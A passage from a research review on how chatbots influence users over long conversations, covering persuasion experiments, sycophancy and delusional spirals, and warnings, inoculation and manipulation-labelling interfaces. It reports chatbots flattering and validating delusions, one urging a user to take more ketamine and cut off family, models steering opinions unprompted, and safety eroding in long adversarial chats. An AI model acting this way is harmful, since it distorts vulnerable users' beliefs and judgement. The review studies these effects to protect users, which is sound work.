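A very rough comparison with other experiments suggests that weeks of ordinary use made little difference. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single conversation with no weeks of chatting beforehand moved people by about 10 points out of 100. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, the standard deviation would be about 29 points, making the shift about 0.35 standard deviations, almost the same as Kalla's figure. But the two projects used different chatbots and issues. If Kalla's participants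 were harder to persuade, or the chatbot was less persuasive, this could have hidden a real loss of resistance. Many participants in both projects presumably also used chatbots in their own time.

Kalla's trial also provides little evidence about attachment, because people used the chatbot for whatever they liked, and long exposure does not necessarily create a bond.

### Memory and personal detail

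Supporters of socioaffective alignment expected that chatbots would form stronger bonds once they could remember their users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving half of the chatbots summaries of earlier conversations. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous chats, people whose chatbot had the summaries averaged 84 out of 100, while the others averaged 33. Yet memory made no detectable difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14 points for a warm manner. People also thought that warm chatbots without memory were better at remembering them than cold ones, and a friendly question such as "how are you getting on?" may be enough to give that impression.

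Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, looked more closely at the effect of giving a chatbot personal information about its user. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. Some used a chatbot with no information about them, some used one with summaries of their previous chats, and others used one with a profile based on a long survey about their personality, hobbies and recent life events. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on how many days they had used it than on what information it had about them. Personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, and the two kinds had different effects.

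This makes time look more important than memory, which fits the worry about long use. But everyone in the study talked to a chatbot on all five days, so we can't compare them with people who didn't. Some of the change might come from answering the same questions every evening, or from getting used to the study. The same problem affects a task that Akbulut and colleagues gave people after the last session. Participants asked the AI for new uses for a household object, and some of its suggestions were impossible. Accepting an impossible suggestion is a better sign of poor scrutiny than accepting a reasonable one. Since people did the task only once, we can use it to compare kinds of chatbot, but not to tell whether the five days made anyone less careful.

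Warmth and personal detail don't seem to make a single conversation more persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people decided whether an imaginary city, Harborview, should follow expert advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then presented the same prewritten objections to everyone. Some versions of the assistant added greetings, praise and emojis, some explained the objections through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and some did both. The plain version, which did neither, was the most persuasive.

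People had known about Harborview for only a few minutes, so their opinions were easy to change. In every version, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Someone who is irritated by praise like "Great question!" from an assistant they have just met may still believe what a companion they are attached to tells them.

### Following advice without being convinced

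People sometimes take advice from an AI without having a relationship with it. Akbulut and colleagues cite work led by Lennart Luettgau of the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships and later reported following its advice. They also cite an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so people seem to consider the reasons they are given.

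That check fails when a chatbot can make bad advice sound good. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when people were told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers, who earned money for steering people, had less effect. If an unfamiliar chatbot can already do this, a user's attachment to a companion chatbot may add little to its influence, at least on subjects the user finds difficult.

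People can also act on advice while their beliefs stay the same. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed how they explained inflation, how well they understood economics or how uncertain they were. People seem to have used the assistant to decide what to do about beliefs they already had.

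Effects on political attitudes and actions can also differ. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that the effects on people's attitudes were not correlated with the effects on their actions. In the Harborview experiment, warmth and personal detail changed how much people's confidence in the experts shifted, but did not detectably change their decisions about the budget.

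We therefore can't treat the extra reliance in the four-week trial as a sign that people had become easier to convince. A user who is fond of a chatbot may follow its suggestion to skip a party because it is easy, or because they want to tell it afterwards that they did, like the patient who took a drug to please the doctor.

So far, researchers have shown that a warm chatbot makes people sadder to part from it, slightly more reliant on it and keener to have an AI companion in future. They haven't shown that attachment changes what people believe, except about AI itself. They haven't ruled it out either, because few of the people they studied were strongly attached. In the four-week trial, average scores for sadness, reliance and feeling understood were all below 50 out of 100. Before the trial, only 4% of participants, about 80 people, used AI every day for company or emotional support.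 That left about 16 for each version of the chatbot, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect on the users people worry about most.

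## When long chats strengthen what the user already believes

Most of the trials so far tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds, but in many of the worst reported cases the chatbot agreed with its user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

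A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user can strengthen what the user already believes. For example, a man who suspects that his colleagues are excluding him may treat each agreeable reply as a second opinion, even though the reply is based only on his own account. He then returns with a stronger claim, and the chatbot agrees again. He doesn't argue against its replies because he saves his objections for his sister, who thinks he is wrong.

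### Ten agreeable replies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how fast this can go:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

As an illustration, suppose the man starts out 10% sure, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose he also assumes that the chatbot is an impartial adviser, with a 60% chance of agreeing if he is right and a 40% chance if he is wrong. Each reply that agrees with him then multiplies his odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

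| Agreeable replies so far | How sure he is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 10 | 86% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong about the chatbot, which would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. The two chances are therefore equal, the multiplier is 1, and after ten replies he should still be 10% sure. Even if the first reply had been evidence, the other nine mostly repeated it, and counting it once would have taken him only to 14%.

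Chandra and colleagues simulated a fuller version of this. In each of 100 rounds, an imaginary user states an opinion and a chatbot answers with one piece of evidence. Some replies are sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot gives whatever evidence best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. In the others, it reports a true fact chosen at random. The user starts undecided and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Almost no users became at least 99% sure of something false when the chatbot really was impartial. The share was already clearly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were.

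Forbidding the chatbot to invent things helped, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better. They weren't fooled by a chatbot that flattered them constantly, but one that flattered them up to half the time still misled some of them. Selectively chosen facts misled these users more effectively than invented ones, probably because they were harder to detect.

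The simulated users never get tired or grow fond of the chatbot, so a spiral doesn't require any loss of resistance. However, the chatbot is their only source of information. The simulation shows that spirals are possible among careful people, but it gives little evidence of how often they happen to people who can also consult a sister, a doctor or a newspaper.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had told their stories to journalists. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

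More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. One user was told that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2%, the chatbots implied that they were sentient. About 15.5% of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. One person started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. People worry that absorption in role-play can lead to this kind of belief.

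Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic interest may keep people talking, or people may be more likely to express it in conversations they already want to continue. The typical conversation had only 14 messages, so these users built up their beliefs over many separate chats as well as a few very long ones.

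The biggest weakness of the study by Moore and colleagues is that it has no comparison group. They left out logs without signs of delusion and didn't label the chats of people who came to no harm. Their definition of sycophancy also includes summarising what the user has just written, which chatbots do with everyone and good listeners do too. So we don't know whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users.

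#### Who was leading whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in logs from the same project to test whether users would have developed the same beliefs anyway, with the chatbots only echoing them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The half-life in the table is the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve.

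| Whose delusional messages | Whose later messages | Half-life | Odds of another delusional message, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 2.5 turns | 3.0 times higher |
| User's | User's | 2.4 turns | 1.5 times higher |
| Chatbot's | User's | 0.8 turns | 1.5 times higher |
| User's | Chatbot's | 0.5 turns | 1.3 times higher |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect, but that effect soon faded. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies lasted. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps spinning after someone else sets it going. A version of their model without any chatbot influence on users fitted the logs clearly worse.

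This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo users, but it isn't proof. If a user pastes in something alarming they read online, the chatbot may respond to it before the user writes more about it, so the chatbot will seem to have led the user. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may not be what they believed.

### How common it is

We can't estimate how often this happens from nineteen severe cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300, as severe in how much they could distort the user's picture of reality. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

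Conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality usually did so because Claude validated what the user already thought, and rarely because of outright fabrication. Some users presented technical glitches or coincidences as proof that people were stalking them and asked "am I crazy?", and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified grew worse as the conversation went on, and users rarely tested their beliefs against anything else.

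Other users relied on Claude's judgement instead of their own. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text back, and seldom questioned the answer. These conversations mostly stayed at the same level, with users returning for the next verdict or script. Some later regretted sending what Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". This looks more like delegation than a spiral, though in both cases the user does little to scrutinise the answers.

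People gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because it didn't feel false. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore end up rewarding responses that distort users' beliefs or judgement.

The rates are rough because they come from one company's users and an imperfect classifier. Sharma and colleagues also assessed each conversation separately, so a suspicion that grew a little every evening for a month would have looked like thirty mild conversations.

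### Three weeks of agreement

If agreement drives the loop, people who talk to a sycophantic chatbot should become surer of themselves than people who talk to an impartial one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The three versions had the same instructions about tone. Over three weeks, those assigned a chatbot had twelve conversations of 7 to 20 turns about personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable plan such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

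People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and their certainty didn't rise over the three weeks. They were also just as ready to admit they might be wrong. They did feel more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them, so a lack of challenge may matter more than praise.

This is the best experimental evidence against the loop, but a single suspicion had few chances to grow from one session to the next, because the chatbot forgot each conversation and people chose from 16 topics. Spirals may also be too rare to show up in an average. If one conversation in 1,300 is severe, we would expect about ten severe ones in the whole trial.

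The sycophantic version made people almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation left people feeling that they had already talked the problem through enough. This could weaken a defence other than counterarguing. The man's best protection is his sister, and she can't help if he no longer feels the need to ask her. However, people in the three-week trial spent as much time with others as before.

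Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single sycophantic conversation made people's political views more extreme or made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. In their own test with 1,099 people, those who had one sycophantic conversation didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who had a neutral one. Different comparisons may explain some of the disagreement, since a sycophantic chatbot looks more harmful when compared with one that challenges people than with one that takes no side.

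### Influence that nobody asked for

Chatbots can also move people away from what they believe without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism had gone too far, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When the model had no instructions about which side to take, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with the control group. Instructions to hold that view raised the shift to 0.96 points, and instructions to hold the opposite view moved people 0.38 points the other way.

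The chatbot was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations without an assigned side, yet people who had disagreed with its leaning moved towards it most. If it had only strengthened existing opinions, those people should have moved further away. A chatbot can evidently praise everything a user says and still steer the conversation. Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy made people feel that the chatbot agreed with them and was persuasive, but they found no link between sycophancy and how far opinions moved. This is only weak evidence that there is no link, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations weren't sycophantic. The experiment also tested just one model and one topic, and some people may have felt pressure to give the progressive answer on that topic.

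Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in simulated everyday chats that began with questions from Reddit. Of 7,657 replies from five language models, all but three used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions. The researchers counted encouragement as persuasion, and the most common technique was an appeal to logic, so almost any useful advice would probably have qualified. They did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. But their results suggest that users are unlikely to spot influence by watching for unusual replies, since nearly every reply uses a persuasive technique.

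Users and chatbots influence each other. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the chatbot changed its position more than the human did, and both changed more when the chatbot had personal information about the user. Personal stories were the messages most likely to precede a change of position by either side. People tell more such stories as a conversation gets longer, such as the man's account of the meeting.

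### Chatbots change over a long chat

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so earlier messages can affect later replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tended to agree with users more when given earlier interactions or a profile of the user, though this varied between models. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) looks more broadly at how a model's answers or actions change after it debates a subject or reads about it. Most tests of sycophancy have been short, often five turns or fewer, and *SPINE* (2026) extends them to 25.

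Models' safety behaviour can also weaken over long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users pushed models towards unsafe replies. The share of safe replies dropped steeply within about ten messages and kept falling. The users' messages became safer again later in the conversations, but the models' replies did not improve to match, which suggests the earlier exchanges were still affecting the models. This resembles the flywheel in the delusional chat logs.

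The clearest evidence on delusions comes from *DelusionEval* (2026), which used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Researchers gave newer models either more or less of each history to continue. Models behaved in delusion-linked ways substantially more often when given more of the history, and newer models weren't reliably better. Because the researchers controlled the length, the users' state of mind can't explain the difference. But the histories contained an older chatbot's delusional replies, and the conversations might never have reached that point if the model being tested had written the replies from the start.

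Models don't all deteriorate in the same way. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated users in growing distress, some with a delusion and some without. Some smaller open models recognised the distress equally well in both groups, but intervened much less for the users with a delusion once the danger became serious. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated the gradual onset of psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 quickly treated the early signs as a clinical matter and advised the user to stop the conversation. The researchers thought it did so too soon, before it had helped the user test the beliefs against reality.

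### Illness, loneliness and the chatbot

Long chats may be a symptom of psychosis, since someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. People had delusions about radio and television too, and Mehta and colleagues note that such technologies can supply the content of a delusion without causing it. Users also choose how long they chat, so loneliness could lead to both heavy use and odd beliefs.

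Some of the evidence fits this objection. Sharma and colleagues found more distortion among users who seemed vulnerable or attached to Claude. The trouble may have begun with those users, but perhaps the likeliest explanation is that chatbots do the most harm to people who are already struggling. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weak social ties no more than others, but they measured advice-seeking and satisfaction, and their participants weren't ill. Torres's clean medical history is only weak evidence against the objection, because people having a first psychotic episode may have no history of mental illness.

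Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, but they could learn from changes that companies make to their models for other reasons. Frantzi and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that it found "noticeably more sycophantic". If illness alone explains the spirals, the same users should have sent roughly as many delusional messages under that update as after it. In practice, other changes could make such a comparison hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues saw worrying conversations become more common in users' feedback from mid-2025, around the release of new Claude models, but couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people giving feedback had changed.

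Recording people's mental health, sleep and social contact before they start using chatbots heavily, then following them over time, would help establish which came first. A randomised trial could also go further than three weeks of changing dilemmas by having people repeatedly discuss one mild suspicion that someone can later check, such as that a neighbour is avoiding them. The chatbot would remember the suspicion and either agree or stay neutral. If confidence rose only with the agreeable chatbot, loneliness and illness couldn't explain the difference, because random assignment would spread them evenly between the groups. The trial would have to stop well short of delusion, so it couldn't show whether the same process makes people ill.

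## Whether warnings and inoculation last through a conversation

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users did better if they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. A warning at the start can give real people the same knowledge, but the first bad advice may not come until two hours into a pleasant conversation. In the early 1960s, psychologists began testing ways to protect people against later persuasion, using messages about toothbrushing and penicillin.

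### Vaccinating people against arguments

William McGuire thought that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs. On this view, a belief that nobody attacks is like a child raised in a germ-free house, who is healthy but has no immunity. He looked for such beliefs in health advice that students took for granted. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four: that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, that everyone should see a doctor every year, that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin has greatly benefited mankind.

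His 168 students read 600-word messages in what they thought was a test of analytical ability. Some messages attacked a belief with two arguments and supposed facts, and others defended it. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief, such as that yearly check-ups catch illness early. A refutational defence raised objections, such as that check-ups for everyone would swamp the health service, and then answered them. At the end, the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

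| What students read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

Answering the objections in advance preserved almost all of the belief, while supporting reasons preserved little. But before any attack, the students who had read only supporting reasons were the most confident, at 13.48, so confidence was a poor guide to resistance. An agreeable chatbot that keeps giving users reasons for what they already think is providing something like a supportive defence. Users may become surer without getting better at answering a good objection. The comparison is loose, though, because few opinions are as rarely challenged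 as the belief in brushing one's teeth.

Researchers usually attribute the effect of inoculation to threat and practice in refuting. Threat is the discovery that a belief is open to attack, which gives people a reason to defend it. Practice in refuting equips them to do so. McGuire thought that students who read only supporting reasons ignored them because they seemed too obvious to need stating. Once a refutation had shown students that the belief was vulnerable, the same reasons helped them defend it, even against new objections.

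Refutation alone gave no protection against new objections in this experiment, though McGuire's other studies had found some. This makes it hard to inoculate chatbot users against particular claims, because a chatbot can always produce an argument that nobody prepared them for. Students who read the refutation after the attack ended up at 12.31, so refutation worked as well after the attack as before it. But they read everything in one two-hour session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

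### How inoculation fades

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the research on inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports the average effects it found as about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person is more resistant than about 64 to 67% of uninoculated people. Banas and Rains also found what *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) calls "umbrella protection", or resistance to arguments that the inoculation never mentioned. This is more encouraging for chatbot users than McGuire's result with new objections.

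The meta-analysis suggests that protection weakens after about two weeks. More recently, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 participants over time in five experiments on misinformation. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped restore the effect, which suggests that people lose protection partly because they forget. Protection that fades over weeks could last through a two-hour chat but weaken over months of conversations with an AI companion.

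Many newer inoculations teach people to recognise tactics, such as false dilemmas or emotional language, instead of answering particular arguments. This works better for chatbot persuasion, because nobody knows in advance what a chatbot will argue. Researchers ran 90-second videos of this kind as YouTube ads, and viewers became about 5% better at identifying the tactics.

Identifying a tactic doesn't always help people judge a claim. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it. They got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. But a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments found that people judged information better without becoming distrustful of everything.

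### Warnings and the time to prepare

Forewarning leaves people to work out their own answers, so time to think ought to help. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high-school students, either minutes ahead or just beforehand, that they would hear a talk on why teenagers shouldn't be allowed to drive. The experiment is weak evidence that earlier notice strengthens resistance, though psychologists often cite it for that. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) calculated that, compared with students who heard no talk, those warned minutes ahead moved 0.09 standard deviations towards the speaker and those warned just beforehand moved 0.16. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. William Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found that a delay between the warning and the message made no difference to how well warnings worked.

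How people use the time between a warning and a message may matter more than how much of it they have. In two experiments in 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students write down their thoughts during that time. By Wood and Quinn's calculations, warned students ended up about 0.75 standard deviations less persuaded than students who heard the same message without a warning. Across 17 studies, the average benefit of a warning was about half as large, at 0.38. The students thought of objections in advance, but being asked to write may have prompted some of them to prepare when they otherwise wouldn't have.

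At first, though, a warning can move people towards the view they expect to hear. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, this shift was 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people gave way early to avoid looking gullible later. The shift seems to be shallow, because it tends to disappear when researchers cancel the message.

Warnings work best on subjects that affect people directly. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the topic mattered to the students and by 0.17 when it didn't. So a warning may do more for a patient whose chatbot criticises their medicine than for someone taking in dozens of small claims about products, neighbours and the news.

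Wood and Quinn included only studies in which people expected the message within 15 minutes of the warning. Their averages therefore describe warnings that people had just received, and can't show whether a warning still works hours later.

### What happens when something distracts people first

In a few experiments, researchers warned people and then kept their minds busy, for example with arithmetic or word problems, before presenting the message. This is similar to a user reading a notice, becoming absorbed in a role-play and only later meeting a doubtful claim. R. Glen Hass and Kathleen Grady published one such experiment in 1975, Chen (not the Chen who worked on campaign costs) published two in 1992, and Romero, Agnew and Insko ran another in 1996.

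The table gives Wood and Quinn's figures for each, in standard deviations. It compares warned people with unwarned people who received the same message. A negative number means the warning made people harder to persuade.

| Experiment | Warning alone | Warning, then distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and others, first experiment | −1.50 | 0.56 |
| Chen and others, second experiment | −1.57 | 0.12 |
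| Romero, Agnew and Insko | −0.69 | 0.06 |
| Hass and Grady | −0.41 | −0.76 |

In the first three experiments, the distraction eliminated the warning's benefit. People seem to have needed the interval to prepare their objections, but they had to spend it doing arithmetic. This is the strongest reason in the older research to doubt that a notice at the start of an absorbing chat will still protect people later. The groups were small, though. Only 21 people in Romero's experiment had both the warning and the distraction, and the confidence interval for them runs from −0.50 to 0.61, so some of the benefit may have remained.

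In Hass and Grady's study, by contrast, warnings still worked after a distraction and a delay. Some of those warnings told people that someone intended to persuade them. Hass and Grady thought this kind of warning could make people resistant whatever the topic, without their having to prepare arguments. A general notice that a chatbot may try to persuade its users is closer to this than to a warning about a particular speech, so it might work better after distraction, but the evidence is one comparison involving 60 people.

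Even the discouraging results may understate the problem in long chats. Participants finished the arithmetic before the message began, so they could give the message their full attention. Someone still absorbed in a role-play may have neither a prepared objection to a doubtful claim nor the attention to think of one.

### A short warning before a political chat

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The 3,208 American participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In the first experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country needs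 more emphasis on traditional family ties.

Orchinik and Rand report that the warning cut attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37 to 59%). But when they pooled the same data in points, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, which seems to be only about a quarter of the 8.42-point change among people who weren't warned.

The two figures differ because they combine the topics differently. Orchinik and Rand got 48% by taking the cut on each topic as a percentage of the shift among unwarned people on that topic, then averaging the percentages. The figure of a quarter comes from dividing the average cut by the average shift, and these two averages seem to weight the experiments differently. The average cut of 2.06 points is close to the 1.81 points in the housing experiment, which had about 500 people in each group. The second experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group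 for any one topic, so it counted for less in that average. The average shift of 8.42 points appears to give the two experiments more equal weight.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people move 4 points on housing and 12 points on family policy without a warning, and a warning reduces those shifts by half, or 2 and 6 points. If the housing experiment is so large that it gets 90% of the weight, the average cut is 2.4 points. If the average shift without a warning counts both topics equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30%, even though the warning halved persuasion on each topic.

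A quarter is therefore probably too low, but 48% may be too high. In a group of fewer than 30, unwarned people will sometimes change their views a lot by chance, which makes the warning look more effective on that topic than it is. The estimated percentage also looks more precise, because the researchers are dividing by a larger shift, so that topic counts for more in the average. The real reduction may well lie between the two figures, which would still be a good result for a warning of a few sentences.

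Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50, which was not a detectable difference. But the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 4 points, which is larger than the whole effect of the general warning. People also started chatting soon after reading the warning, so they had little time to prepare for the arguments they now expected.

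The warning didn't detectably lower people's trust in AI generally, which is reassuring. But the chatbot was always trying to persuade, so these experiments can't show whether warned people would also have resisted an honest chatbot with good evidence. Orchinik and Rand call for tests of whether warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical. The conversations only had to last at least three exchanges, so the warning was still fresh.

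### Labels that appear during the chat

A warning doesn't have to last if the interface keeps renewing it. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics as they occur. They tested it with 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful aim. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing their money towards risky decisions.

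After the chatbot's third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

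This effect is much larger than Orchinik and Rand's, perhaps because people find it easier to resist when they can see which words are manipulative. But the first notice alone might have produced most of the effect, since Smith and colleagues tested all the parts together. They also didn't test the interface on an honest chatbot, so it's unclear whether people would have rejected good advice that was mislabeled.

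The labels were also more accurate than any real product could currently produce. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took the labels from that plan. When two researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance.

#### Sixteen ways to respond

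Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that people in the DISARM group wrote. They found 16 kinds of response, which they put into five broader categories. Some messages were of more than one kind.

| Group | Share of messages | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| Going along | 40.5% | Continued cooperatively (38.8%), gave a brief reply (10.1%) |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | Questioned the reasoning (12.7%), explained why the advice didn't suit them (12.0%), gave a counterexample (3.9%), asked for sources (1.1%) |
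| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | Asked for specifics (11.8%), refused a suggestion (6.6%), asked for other views (5.5%), told it to drop an argument or style (1.0%) |
| Showing feelings | 7.0% | Expressed disbelief (5.4%), discomfort (1.0%) or hostility (0.7%) |
| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | Pointed out a pattern of steering (3.2%), asked if it was manipulating them (1.1%), ordered it to stop (0.4%) |

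Although the labels were about the chatbot's motives, people disputed what it told them six times as often as they challenged its motives for saying it. One asked it to "Provide citations", and another asked whether an app sold people's data. Knowing about the manipulation may have made them examine the advice more closely without making them want to accuse the chatbot.

The large share of cooperative messages is less worrying than it looks. The label appeared only after the third reply, so as many as 37% of the messages may have been sent before anyone had seen it. Smith and colleagues didn't classify the messages of people without labels, so we can't tell how much of the pushback the interface caused.

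People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Going along may have made them easier to persuade, or the advice may have convinced them and so they stopped objecting. Neither challenging the chatbot's motives nor the length of the conversation was reliably linked to which way people moved. But every conversation had between seven and ten messages, which is too narrow a range to show whether long chats weaken resistance.

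### An alert at the moment it matters

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings before a chat with warnings during it. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then prepare a presentation about social media. At ten points in the 28 turns, the researchers had the chatbot try to steer people, for instance by flattering them, claiming human memories or praising an expensive hotel over a cheaper one with better ratings. A cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate language model detected one of these tactics.

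| Protection | How often people followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alert during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss had a statistically clear effect. Half of the people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these alerts. But each group had only 30 people, and the gap of about 6 points between this alert and the briefing could easily be due to chance. The briefings may also have worked, and if so, their effect lasted through much of a 30-to-40-minute session. Practice in writing a manipulative message, a kind of inoculation, showed no sign of adding anything to the briefing.

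People resisted without seeming to recognise the manipulation. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a steering message. People who received the dismissable alerts flagged hardly more than those without protection, and didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards, so measuring awareness alone would have missed the alerts' effect. Perhaps the alerts made them pause and compare the hotels, or perhaps they didn't bother to flag messages that had already triggered an alert.

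False alarms make the result harder to interpret. Compared with the researchers' script, the detector raised about four extra alerts per person and missed about one of the ten planned tactics, for a total of roughly 13 alerts in 28 turns. Alerts this frequent may have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested, which would protect them from a bad hotel but could also put them off a good one.

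### Labels that name the source

Labelling a message as AI-generated is simpler than detecting manipulation, but it identifies only the author. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy written by a language model. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

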